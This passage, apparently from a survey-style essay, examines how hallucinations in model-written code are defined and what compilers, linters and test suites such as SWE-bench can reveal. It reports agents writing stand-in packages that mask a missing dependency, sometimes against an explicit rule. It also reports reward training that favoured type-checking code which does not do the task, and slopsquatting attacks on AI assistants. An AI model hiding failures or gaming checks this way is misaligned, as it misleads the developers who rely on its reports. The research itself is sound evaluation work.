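The table applies eight of these definitions to six faults. The slow routine gives correct answers but takes far too long for the job, although the user never mentioned speed. The removed function existed in an older version of a library, but the user has a newer one. LinkedQueue is the queue whose comments describe linked nodes it doesn't have. A few verdicts come from the papers' own examples, and the rest from applying the published wording.

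| Definition | Missing bracket | Nonexistent package | Off-by-one error | Slow routine | Removed function | LinkedQueue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | No category for it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tian and colleagues | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Only if it exceeds a set limit | Yes | Yes by the wording, no by the tests |
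| Voronkova and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if a test times out | Yes | No, if it passes the tests |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Yes | Usually not | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues | No | Yes | No by the definition, yes by the categories | No by the definition, yes by the categories | Yes | Yes |
| Dasu, Kundu and Tan | No | Yes | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| Miranda-Pena and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

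Researchers all count the use of a nonexistent package as a hallucination. They disagree about off-by-one errors because some look at whether the code works and others look at where the fault came from. Whether slow code counts depends on whether a model can violate a requirement that nobody stated. Zhang and colleagues think it can. Tian and colleagues put time and memory limits into the prompt, so a program that exceeds them has failed an explicit instruction.

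Researchers nearly agree about the removed function, but whether the call is a hallucination can depend on which version of the library is installed. The call was correct when programmers wrote the code that the model learned from, and it still works with the older library. In the API misuse study, the researchers left outdated calls unlabeled because a short piece of code doesn't show which version of a library it is for. The debugger test doesn't settle the question either, because the debugger could replace the call or could install the older library and leave the program as it is.

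LinkedQueue shows that a narrower definition can include code that a broader one misses. Voronkova and colleagues define hallucination broadly enough to include a missing bracket, but in practice they would miss LinkedQueue because it returns the right items. Dasu, Kundu and Tan exclude most ordinary bugs, but they count LinkedQueue because its comments make false claims. Miranda-Pena and colleagues also care about invention, but they look for it only in the use of libraries, so they would not count LinkedQueue, which uses Python's real list methods.

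### What is left for "bug" to mean

Lee and colleagues' definition makes every defect in generated code a hallucination, which leaves no distinction between hallucinations and other bugs in that code. The same off-by-one error would count as a hallucination only if a model wrote it. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) finds that most kinds of bug in such code also occur in code written by people, and that only a small proportion of the studies it covers name hallucination as the cause. Nobody could report such a finding under Lee and colleagues' definition, because all of those bugs would be hallucinations. It would also be impossible to ask, as Krycho did, whether a model that hallucinates will make other mistakes too.

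Another problem with the code quality group is that it sets no threshold for how cluttered or slow code must be to count as a hallucination. Most long programs contain an unnecessary line or a loop that could be faster, so without a threshold they would all count as containing a hallucination.

A good argument for definitions based on outcomes is that people can apply them consistently. Anyone who runs the same tests on the same program should get the same verdict, without needing a theory of what happened inside the model. Such a definition is enough for Voronkova and colleagues, who want to warn developers about code that will fail, but the word "incorrect" would serve that purpose equally well without suggesting a cause. They propose that models often hallucinate because their attention drifts away from the prompt. This could explain why a model misreads a request, but it is a less natural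 explanation for an off-by-one error or a call to a function that has since been removed.

### Judging what the code was grounded in

The narrower definitions distinguish hallucinations from bugs, but they require someone to judge what caused a fault. Liu and colleagues discuss a program that was supposed to compute XOR, an operation that gives 1 when two binary digits differ and 0 when they match. The model's program correctly gave 0 for two ones, but gave 1 for two zeros. They classify this as a conflict with knowledge of computer theory. They concede that the model may have recalled the rule correctly and made a mistake while coding it, which would make the same fault a reasoning error, but they consider this less likely.

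Their annotators largely agreed on the types, causes and effects of hallucinations. Pairs of annotators scored between 0.76 and 0.96 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People can therefore learn to apply the scheme consistently, but they may still be wrong about the causes, since two annotators can make the same plausible guess.

The debugger test instead requires judging what the program was grounded in. Suppose a model tries to reverse a piece of text in Python with `text.reverse()`. Lists have a `reverse` method but text does not, so the debugger writes `text[::-1]`, which works. The fault was an error if the program was grounded in the task of reversing text, since the repair kept that grounding, but a hallucination if it was grounded in the method, which the debugger replaced. Dasu, Kundu and Tan would call it a hallucination because the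 method doesn't exist. One can check that by looking the method up, so there is no need to imagine a debugger.

The test matters more for false claims, but it is harder to apply to them. Almost any bug makes some comment false. If a function that should add up the first *n* numbers stops one short, the comment "adds up the first *n* numbers" is false of that code, just as LinkedQueue's comments are false of LinkedQueue. Both functions' comments would be true of a better program, so neither makes a claim that "cannot hold" in general. One could distinguish the two cases by how much of the program a fix would change. The adding function keeps its method and needs one number changed, while LinkedQueue needs a different data structure.

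Some cases fall between a bug and a hallucination. For example, a queue might really be a linked list, but walk through every node to find the end each time it adds an item. Its comments say that adding takes constant time, which is false, but someone debugging the code could make them true by adding a variable that tracks the last node. One reader could reasonably call this a bug and another a hallucination. Dasu, Kundu and Tan mostly avoid such cases in their benchmark, because each impossible request comes with a note explaining why nobody can satisfy it. Developers reviewing ordinary generated code don't have such a note, so they must work out for themselves which of its claims are false.

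## What a successful compile or lint shows

Compilers and linters can find some faults in a program without running it. A compiler works in stages, and each stage rejects faults that the previous one lets through. A linter can then search for more. Passing these checks is evidence that the code does what the user asked only where the rules cover that request.

### What each stage rejects

A compiler first parses the program, which means working out how the text divides into statements and expressions. It rejects text that breaks the grammar, such as text with an unclosed bracket. Next, in name resolution, it links each name to a definition and rejects names that have none. It then does type checking, which verifies that each value suits the operation that uses it.

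Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, illustrate this with an unfinished function in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. The function should test whether a piece of text is a whole number. It has already converted the text to a number, `num`, and breaks off at `parseInt(num`. Only the last of these five continuations can compile:

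| Continuation | Rejected by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `parseInt(num;` | Parser | The bracket never closes |
| `parseInt(number` | Name resolution | Nothing has the name `number` |
| `parseInt(num()` | Type checker | A number is not a function |
| `parseInt(num, 10)` | Type checker | `parseInt` expects text, not a number |
| `parseInt(num.toString()` | Nothing | |

CodeLlama 34B, an open model from Meta, wrote the fourth version. It would probably have worked if the compiler had accepted it, because JavaScript converts the number to text automatically. Type checkers therefore reject some code that works.

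A linter may still flag problems in a program that compiles, such as a comparison that is always true. Linters matter more in Python, which checks little beyond the grammar before it runs a program. A Python developer needs a linter or type checker to find an undefined name before the program runs.

LinkedQueue passes every stage despite its false comments because it uses real list methods correctly. A lint rule could flag `pop(0)`, the slow removal, but it would also flag short queues where the speed doesn't matter. Ordinary lint rules do not check whether comments match the code.

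### Why no tool can decide whether code is right

The first obstacle is that the user's intention is not in the code. Suppose one user asks for the total of a list and another asks for the average, and the model gives both a function that returns the total. The two files are identical, so a tool that reads only the file must give the same result for both, which will be wrong for one of them.

A written specification removes that obstacle but leaves another. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in 1953, is about properties of what a program computes, such as "returns twice its input". If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

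Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program doubles its input. For any program P and input x, we can write a program Q that takes a number *n*, runs P on x, discards the result and returns 2*n*. Q doubles its input if P stops on x, and never returns if P runs forever. Checking Q with the tool would therefore reveal whether P stops on x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program and input, so no such tool can exist.

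The theorem allows for tools that give the right answer for many programs but sometimes err, give up or never finish. Type checkers avoid the problem by answering an easier question about how a program's parts fit together. The theorem also applies only to a program's results, not to how its code is written, so a tool could easily check whether LinkedQueue defines a node if somebody told it that the user wanted one.

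### How many wrong programs a compiler removes

A successful parse is little evidence that a program is correct. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 programs are wrong, including 2 with syntax errors, in line with the rate of 0.002 that Tian and colleagues found in models from 2024 and earlier. A parser rejects those 2 and accepts the other 998, of which 398 are wrong, so the share of wrong programs falls from 40% to 39.9%.

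Full compilation removes more, because most compile errors are not errors of grammar. Mündler and colleagues found that 94% of the compile errors in their models' TypeScript came from failed type checks. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, measured both how often programs compiled and how often they passed their tests. They used 159 short tasks from a TypeScript version of the HumanEval benchmark and ran each model ten times. Putting their results into the formula gives:

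| Model | Wrong before compiling | Wrong programs rejected by the compiler | Wrong among programs that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.3% | 12.8% | 61.1% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 49.7% | 14.9% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.6% | 17.8% | 36.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6% | 5.7% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 25.2% | 6.7% | 23.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17.7% | 10.7% | 16.1% |

*"Wrong" here means that the program fails its tests.*

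A successful compile lowered the chance that a program was wrong by only one to five percentage points. The model that wrote the program was a far better predictor of whether it was wrong. These results come from old models and easy tasks, though, and compilers reject more code in stricter languages. Mündler and colleagues cite compile error rates on hard Rust tasks from 18% for OpenAI's o1-mini to 39% for DeepSeek R1.

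### Making models write code that type-checks

Another way to measure how much compiling matters is to force programs to compile and count how many more of them work. In type-constrained decoding, software checks each token before adding it to the program. If no continuation after that token could satisfy the type checker, the software sets the token's probability to zero and draws another. After `parseInt(num`, it searches for operations that turn a number into text, finds `.toString()` and lets the model write it. The software rarely rejects a token. With Gemma 2 2B, it accepted the first token drawn 99.4% of the time.

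Two experiments applied the same method to the same models and reached opposite conclusions about whether it helps:

| Experiment | Model | Programs that compile | Programs that pass their tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mündler and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 83.8% → 93.1% | 29.1% → 30.2% |
| | CodeLlama 34B | 86.5% → 95.6% | 41.0% → 43.4% |
| | Qwen2.5 32B | 97.3% → 99.7% | 79.6% → 81.8% |
| Biagiola and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 91.8% → 90.7% | 35.7% → 32.0% |
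| | CodeLlama 34B | 92.6% → 94.9% | 50.3% → 46.5% |
| | Qwen2.5 32B | 98.1% → 90.9% | 82.3% → 72.3% |

*Each arrow runs from ordinary to type-constrained generation, on HumanEval.*

The weakest model in the first experiment, Gemma 2 2B, had 59 more of its 636 programs compile under the constraint, but only about 7 more pass their tests. For Qwen2.5 32B, across two benchmarks, 15 of the 21 programs that newly compiled worked. Krycho argues that a visible error is a sign of hidden ones. This held for Gemma, whose newly compiling programs worked much less often than its programs in general, but less so for Qwen, whose newly compiling programs worked almost as often as its others. The numbers are small and cover all compile errors, not just invented names, but a compile error seems to be a weaker sign of hidden errors in a stronger model's code.

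The experiments' results differ mainly because Mündler and colleagues constrained only programs that had failed to compile, while Biagiola and colleagues constrained all programs. The checker that guides the model covers only part of TypeScript. It would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints. Constrained models also often ran out of time or tokens.

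One program that the checker rejected was supposed to count even and odd palindromes (numbers that read the same backwards). The model called a function `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript allows but the checker did not. Under the constraint, the model wrote `is` and completed it as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. It then started a helper function that the program never calls. The result passes the type checker but gives wrong answers. Every name in it exists, so a search for invented names would miss the error.

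Training had a similar side effect. Biagiola and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B with a reward for every program that the checker accepted. The checker then accepted more of the model's HumanEval programs, but the share of its unconstrained programs that worked fell by 3.7 percentage points. They think the reward favored programs that type-check without doing the task. Constraints did help with TOML, a simple configuration-file language, when the checker covered the language's full grammar.

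### Invented names that cause no error

Willison's claim that an invented name soon causes an error is most reliable in a language like Rust, whose compiler rejects a program that refers to a name the compiler cannot find. Python raises the error only when the faulty line runs. In one of Tian and colleagues' examples, a program uses a variable `N` that it never defines. A linter can catch this before the program runs, because it only has to look for a definition of `N`. `text.reverse()` is harder to catch, because the linter must first work out that `text` holds a string, and Python does not require programmers to declare this.

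A program can run without a visible error even if it imports a library that doesn't exist. Python programmers often write an import so that the program falls back on a second library if the first is missing. If a model invents the first library, the program will always use the second.

Invented settings can be even harder to notice. JavaScript projects keep their settings in a file named `package.json`, and npm, the standard tool for installing JavaScript packages, ignores entries it doesn't recognize because other tools store their own settings there. A model might add `"minimumNodeVersion": "20"` to keep the project from running on old versions of Node, the program that runs its code. No such setting exists, so the line does nothing. Only a tool with a complete list of permitted settings could reject it.

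Imports can also pass a static check and still fail in practice. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites a test of Python projects that agents had set up. The type checker Pyright found no missing imports in 90% of them, but only 38% passed when the testers imported the packages.

### Invented packages

Researchers have counted package hallucinations more thoroughly than any other kind. Programmers download packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and crates.io for Rust. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI and npm, and neither reviews first uploads. In an attack known as slopsquatting, an attacker collects names that models tend to invent and publishes malware under one of them. When a developer tries to install the invented package, the command succeeds and delivers the attacker's code. Kovacs (2026) reports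 in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* that researchers have used this attack against popular AI assistants to run their own code.

Spracklen and colleagues made the best-known measurement of invented packages. They had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript, and checked the packages in them against lists of real ones. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* recounts that commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages on average and open models 21.7%. Spracklen's study found 205,474 different invented names, 81% of which were each produced by only one model.

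*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on the same prompts. They hallucinated package names at rates of 3.6% to 5.0%, close to the commercial average from two years earlier, but the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, now did about as well as the others. An earlier version of the paper had reported rates about a quarter higher, partly because it counted some correct code as hallucinated. Python packages can be installed under one name and imported under another. The new version checked every doubtful name against the live registries twice, at least 12 hours apart.

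*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* reports a much higher rate for Rust, whose packages are called crates. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, wrote 16,764 pieces of code, and 22.2% of the 48,494 crate names in them were missing from the researchers' list. But this figure comes from comparing names, not from compiling the code, and it probably includes a good deal of correct code. The most frequent "invented" crate was `thread`, which is a module of Rust's standard library. A program that has imported the module can correctly use `thread::spawn`, but the study's method counts the part before `::` as a crate name. Other frequent names, such as `thashset` and `tu32`, look like the real names `HashSet` and `u32` with a stray `t` in front, perhaps left over from a tab character (`\t`).

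Naming a crate in Rust source code does not download it. The developer or the agent must also list the crate in a separate file, `Cargo.toml`. Rust's build tool may then run code from the crate during compilation, so a malicious crate can do damage before the compiler reports success.

Whether a name counts as invented also depends on how many packages the registry holds. *Importing Phantoms* found lower average hallucination rates in JavaScript (15%) than in Python (23%) or Rust (25%). In January 2025, npm held nearly 3.4 million packages, PyPI about 605,000 and crates.io about 170,000, so a name made up at random was more likely to exist on npm. A model could look more reliable in JavaScript partly because more of its guesses matched existing packages by chance. *Importing Phantoms* tries to correct for this by also counting packages first registered after the model's training data ended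 as hallucinations, although an install command treats them like any other package.

### When the package exists

Attackers have not yet claimed many of the invented names. Of the 2,282 names that *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* confirmed as invented, 25 had an owner about six months later, and at least one of those packages had contained malware. The project's list of 104 names that all five models invented was accidentally public for most of that time. People registered those names no more often than the rest, though the sample was too small to detect anything but a large effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries had already removed.

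Checking that a package exists offers no protection once an attacker owns the name. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) calls this check "structurally blind" to such cases. An existing package can also be harmless but wrong for the task. Schipper points out in *Slopsquatting* (2026) that `pip install tabula` works, but installs a tool for formatting text tables that was last updated in 2012. Someone who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs `tabula-py`.

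It is hard to say how common this is. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested small models that run on a developer's own computer and found that half of the 179 suspicious package names were already on PyPI. But 36 of those were `pil`, and `PIL` is the correct name for importing the image library Pillow. Their filter used features such as the number of maintainers, so it could not show whether a package did what the program needed.

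*PackMonitor* (2026) proposes to prevent package hallucination altogether by monitoring names as the model generates them. This resembles type-constrained decoding and has a similar weakness, because a model limited to real package names can still choose the wrong one, such as `tabula`.

### Agents that can look packages up

Most of these rates describe models without tools, whereas an agent can check the package registry. *Slopsquatting When AI Agents Hallucinate Malicious Packages*, a test by the security company TrendAI, found that coding agents with web search invented about half as many packages as models alone.

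Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested more recent agents but measured outdated package versions, not invented ones. They gave two agents 60 tasks, three times each, without mentioning any package. Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of the runs where it used the expected package, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Neither did so in any Python or JavaScript run, where they mostly used install commands that fetch the latest release. GitHub Actions, a service for automating tasks such as testing, has no such command. Both agents relied on memory there and declared outdated versions in all 30 runs. Access to tools therefore helps only if the agent uses them. An outdated version usually installs without error, even if it has a known security flaw.

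*YUL* is also the name of a tool that checks each package an agent declares against the registry and blocks versions that are outdated or don't exist. DeepSeek sometimes distrusted the tool's corrections. In one run it reasoned that "v7 doesn't exist", although v7 did exist. The narrow definition doesn't cover this mistake, because the model denied that a real version existed instead of inventing one.

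An agent can also hide a missing package by writing a stand-in for it. Matter built small projects that needed a package the agents had no legitimate way to obtain, for example because it was on a company's private server. The agents tried to install it, saw the error and usually wrote a stand-in with the same name, after which every import resolved. When SetupX, an agent system that prepares projects to run, used the model Qwen3.5 Plus, it wrote a stand-in in all 16 runs without a rule against doing so and in 15 of 24 runs with one. A simpler system that gave the agent both a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem produced no stand-ins in 16 runs. The missing package did cause an error, as Willison would expect, but the agent's stand-in then kept that error from recurring.

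### How much the types say

How much a successful compile shows depends on how much of the specification the types express. A function that takes a number and returns a number could double its input, halve it or always return 7, and it would compile in each case. But some types allow only one behavior. If a function must accept a value of any type and return a value of that same type, then in a language that rules out crashes, endless loops and special treatment of particular types, it can only return the value it received. It has no other way to produce a value of that type, so a successful compile establishes exactly what the function returns.

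Proof checkers such as Lean go furthest in this direction. In Lean, a type can state a mathematical theorem, and a program of that type is a proof of it. Rice's theorem does not stand in the way, because Lean doesn't have to find the proof. A person or a model supplies it, and Lean checks each step. If Lean accepts a complete proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms it uses. It may still not be the theorem that the user wanted:

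```lean
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The theorem states that `mySort` always returns a list in ascending order, which is true because `mySort` always returns an empty list. The proof checker would accept this, but most linters would warn that `mySort` never uses its input. To rule out such a function, the user would need a second theorem stating that the result contains the same items as the input.

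The two theorems together would fully specify what a sorting function returns, but not how long it takes. Lean treats two functions as equal if they give the same result for every input, so anything it can prove about a fast sorting function is also true of a slow one. For the same reason, proving the claim that LinkedQueue removes items in constant time would require a separate model of how many steps the program takes, and a theorem about that model.

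## What passing the tests shows

A test suite runs the program, so it can catch errors that a compiler accepts, such as wrong totals and misread requests. But it covers only the inputs that somebody chose, and the oracles used to check the outputs can be wrong.

### How a test suite becomes the definition of correctness

A function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take more than 580 years, so testers pick a small sample. If researchers count every program that passes as correct, they are defining correctness by that sample, and a program can count as correct whatever it does on the other inputs.

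OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark SWE-bench uses tests to check code written by models. Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or a request) that programmers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue and the old code, but not the tests, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

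*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such tests can miss. One task asked for a change in how Django, a web framework, hands a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so the human programmers converted it first. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and still passed because the tests tried only a password that was already text. Those patches would fail on a password stored as a number.

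A test can miss a fault because it never runs the faulty code, or because it runs the code on an input that happens to give the right result, like the text "password". The code can also give a wrong result that the test's oracle accepts. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) therefore say in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* that a test "triggers" a fault if the output differs from a correct program's, and "detects" it only if the oracle also flags the difference.

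Researchers on automatic program repair, where software searches for patches that fix bugs, ran into this problem before language models wrote much code. By 2015 they called a patch "plausible" if it passed all the tests, and "correct" only if it fixed the bug. In 2023 the EvalPlus project showed that the same distinction matters for language models. When it expanded the tests of HumanEval and MBPP about 80-fold, pass rates fell by 15%.

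### Wrong programs that pass

The official tests on AtCoder, a programming-contest site, accept few wrong programs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,375 human-written programs that had passed the official tests for 106 AtCoder problems. For each problem, OpenAI's Codex was given the problem statement and one correct solution, and wrote up to 50 new test inputs. Eight accepted solutions supplied the expected outputs, and a separate program checked that each input followed the problem's rules. Codex's tests showed that 589 of the accepted programs, or 2.9%, were wrong. Tests from four other agents raised the total to 906, or 4.4%. Contest problems state exactly what a program must do, so these rates are probably near the low end for programs that pass their tests.

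LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems for language models, generates many of its own tests. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, took model-written solutions that had passed these tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a site where programmers practice on similar problems. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

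Adding more tests of the same kind helps less than one might expect. Let *q* be the chance that a single test exposes a given wrong program. If *n* tests were independent, at least one of them would expose it with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, which quickly approaches 1. But tests generated in the same way tend to succeed and fail together. Ma, Zhang and colleagues approximate this by replacing *n* with an effective number of tests,

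*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the average correlation between the tests' results. However large *n* becomes, the effective number never exceeds 1/*r*. With *q* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.1, even a million tests are worth no more than ten independent ones:

| Number of tests | Chance of exposing the program, independent tests | Chance with correlated tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 69% |
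| 50 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 89% |

*All figures are illustrative.*

Ma, Zhang and colleagues saw the same leveling off when they ran random tests on wrong programs from three contest sites. They did better by having a model analyze people's correct and incorrect solutions before it wrote tests. The resulting suites rejected 91% of the wrong programs, but they rejected every wrong program on file for only a third of the problems.

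Ordinary software projects often have no test for the problem a model is asked to fix. When programmers fix a bug without adding a test, as they often do, the project's test suite passed before the fix and will pass again if the model changes nothing. Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, gave three models 212 small tasks from the history of eight projects written in C. On FFmpeg, which processes audio and video, GPT-4o's code passed the test suite all 56 times the researchers ran it. Two of the researchers also inspected its code for all 75 FFmpeg tasks and judged only 10 solutions correct, so at least 46 of the 56 passes were false. For eight tasks, GPT-4o had returned the code unchanged. The models were old or small and had one attempt each. A current agent would solve more of the tasks, but the suite would be no better at detecting its failures.

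### How much the SWE-bench tests filter out

The projects' programmers wrote the tests in SWE-bench to check one particular patch for each fix, not to separate every right patch from every wrong one. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to strengthen these tests. It first wrote tests for code that was near the human patch but that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote subtly faulty patches and, for each one that still passed the tests, added a test to reject it.

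The researchers ran the new tests on patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. Of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new ones. They examined 100 of these failed patches and found that 47 had faulty logic and another 35 fixed the main case but overlooked others.

These numbers are complete enough for the formula. Thirty agents with 500 tasks each make 15,000 attempts, of which the original tests rejected 3,959. If we count those and the 2,184 as wrong, and everything else as right, we get:

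| Agents | Wrong before testing (*p*) | Wrong ones rejected by the original tests (*d*) | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 41.0% | 64.4% | 19.8% |
| TRAE, originally first | 37.8% | 56.1% | 21.1% |
| live-SWE-agent, originally second | 34.6% | 65.3% | 15.5% |

TRAE had the highest original score, 78.8%, but fell to fifth place under the new tests with 62.2%, while live-SWE-agent moved up to first.

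The calculation assumes that the original tests never rejected a correct patch (*f* = 0), which overstates their accuracy. If a quarter of the rejected patches were correct, *d* would drop to about 58% and *f* would be about 10%. The last column would stay the same, because it depends only on the patches that passed.

The last column depends on how hard somebody looked for errors. An earlier tool, UTBoost, had rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, about 1%. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, looked harder still, at a newer model. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the original tests on 85.0% of the tasks. An AI auditor then searched for any input on which its patch behaved differently from the human one, and only 58.2% of the tasks still had a passing patch. By that standard, nearly a third of the patches that passed were wrong. This figure may be too high, because if an issue doesn't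 say what should happen with an empty file, for example, two patches can treat it differently and both be acceptable. UTBoost's figure was too low.

Some of the false passes come from changes that nobody requested. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that 36.4% of the certainly incorrect patches were wrong because they made faulty extra changes in behavior. imiric had complained about this problem of code doing something the user never asked for. Tests for the requested fix are unlikely to detect such changes.

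### Whether a project would accept the patch

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, compared the SWE-bench tests with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025, along with 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches.

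METR used that 68% as the baseline, so a model would score 50% if maintainers approved 34% of its patches. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not solve the issue or broke other code, and these are false passes by any standard. They rejected others for wordy code or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to measure, so a rejected patch was not necessarily wrong. The models also had no chance to revise their patches in response to comments, as a human contributor normally would. The study shows that a benchmark score overstates how much of an agent's work a project could use without changes, at least for those five models.

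### Correct programs that fail

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, in large part because its tests reject correct code. OpenAI had examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests accepted only one particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that were not in the task description. The other flawed tasks had different problems.

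One of the narrow tests comes from Pylint, a linter for Python. The issue asked for diagrams that show the types a programmer has declared. The human patch happened to add a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import it. A model that solves the problem with a different helper fails with the error "cannot import name 'get_annotation'".

The name appears in the test, not in the model's code, and the model had no way to know that anyone expected it. The failure still looks just like a hallucinated function, and a researcher who counts import errors as hallucinations would record one. Voronkova and colleagues count every program that fails its tests as a hallucination, so they would include a patch that fails this way even if it did everything the issue asked.

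The tests for one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, are too broad. The programmers had fixed three problems in one function with a single patch, and the tests check all three fixes even though the task describes only one of the problems. Models often fixed that problem and still failed the tests.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated 5% to 10%. A model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. Higher scores are probably due partly to memory, since the projects and their fixes are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue did not clearly call for, and the model recalled in its reasoning that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. Passing a test that requires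 something nobody could work out from the task is better evidence that the model has seen the answer than that it can program.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are also broken. An independent audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests. Some tests required the exact class names that the original programmers had used.

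The audits differ on which fault is more common partly because they used different samples. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that a model kept failing, so its engineers were likely to find tests that are too strict. Yu and colleagues ran their new tests only on patches that had already passed, so they could find only tests that are too weak. To estimate both error rates, researchers would have to judge a random sample of all patches without knowing the test results.

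Similar problems occur in benchmarks of short functions. Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, gave six models 865 tasks and examined the 114 that every model failed. Two thirds of these came from the hard part of BigCodeBench, where prompts often leave out details that the tests check. A task might ask for a table without giving the column names, and code fails if its names differ from those in the tests.

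Whether such a rejection is false is sometimes debatable. One task asked for a scan of the addresses in a network. Claude Sonnet 4 skipped the first and last addresses, which networks conventionally reserve, and failed the test. Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model overall, scanned every address and passed. Sharifloo and colleagues consider Claude's choice reasonable but say it did not match a strict test. One could also say that Claude did not do what the prompt asked. Its program would then be a hallucination on the broad definition, even though an experienced network engineer might have written the same thing.

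Even experts sometimes leave a requirement unstated without noticing. When Ma, Mikek and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct formal specification along with the issue, its pass rate rose from 85.0% to between 94.0% and 96.2%. Telling it only which functions and files to change raised the rate to 88.2%. Its coding ability hadn't changed, so many of its original failures were due to missing information. The researchers had access to the hidden tests when they prepared the specifications, so some of that information was probably not in the issue at all.

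People who strengthen tests have to guard against the same fault. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests were too strict in 53 of the 500 tasks and corrected them by hand. If they had dropped those tasks instead, they would have counted 1,683 wrong patches, or 15.2%. Xie and colleagues withdrew 125 findings of error, 123 of them from a single problem, because a vote among a larger set of accepted solutions favored a different output from the expected one. They also discarded 1,094 programs that had failed only on inputs the contest rules forbid.

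Terki, Innan and colleagues (2026), in *QTestBench*, had five models write tests for quantum computing code and compared the tests' verdicts with those of the benchmark's own checker. Both faults appeared on one task, which was to write a small quantum circuit that returns a number. A test by DeepSeek V3.2 accepted programs that returned wrong numbers because it checked only that the required functions existed and never ran the programs on the official inputs. A test by GPT-5.4 rejected the human reference solution because the solution's output differed from the expected number by slightly more than the test allowed.

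Terki and colleagues score tests by multiplying the share of correct programs they accept by the share of wrong ones they reject. A test scores zero if it won't run, accepts every program, or rejects every program. The best model scored 0.71 on one set of tasks and 0.34 on another, although nearly all the tests ran without trouble.

### Tests written by the author of the code

Suppose a shop asks a model for a function that rounds prices to whole dollars, with 50 cents always rounding up. The model writes:

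```python
def round_price(price):
    return round(price)

def test_round_price():
    assert round_price(2.5) == 2
```

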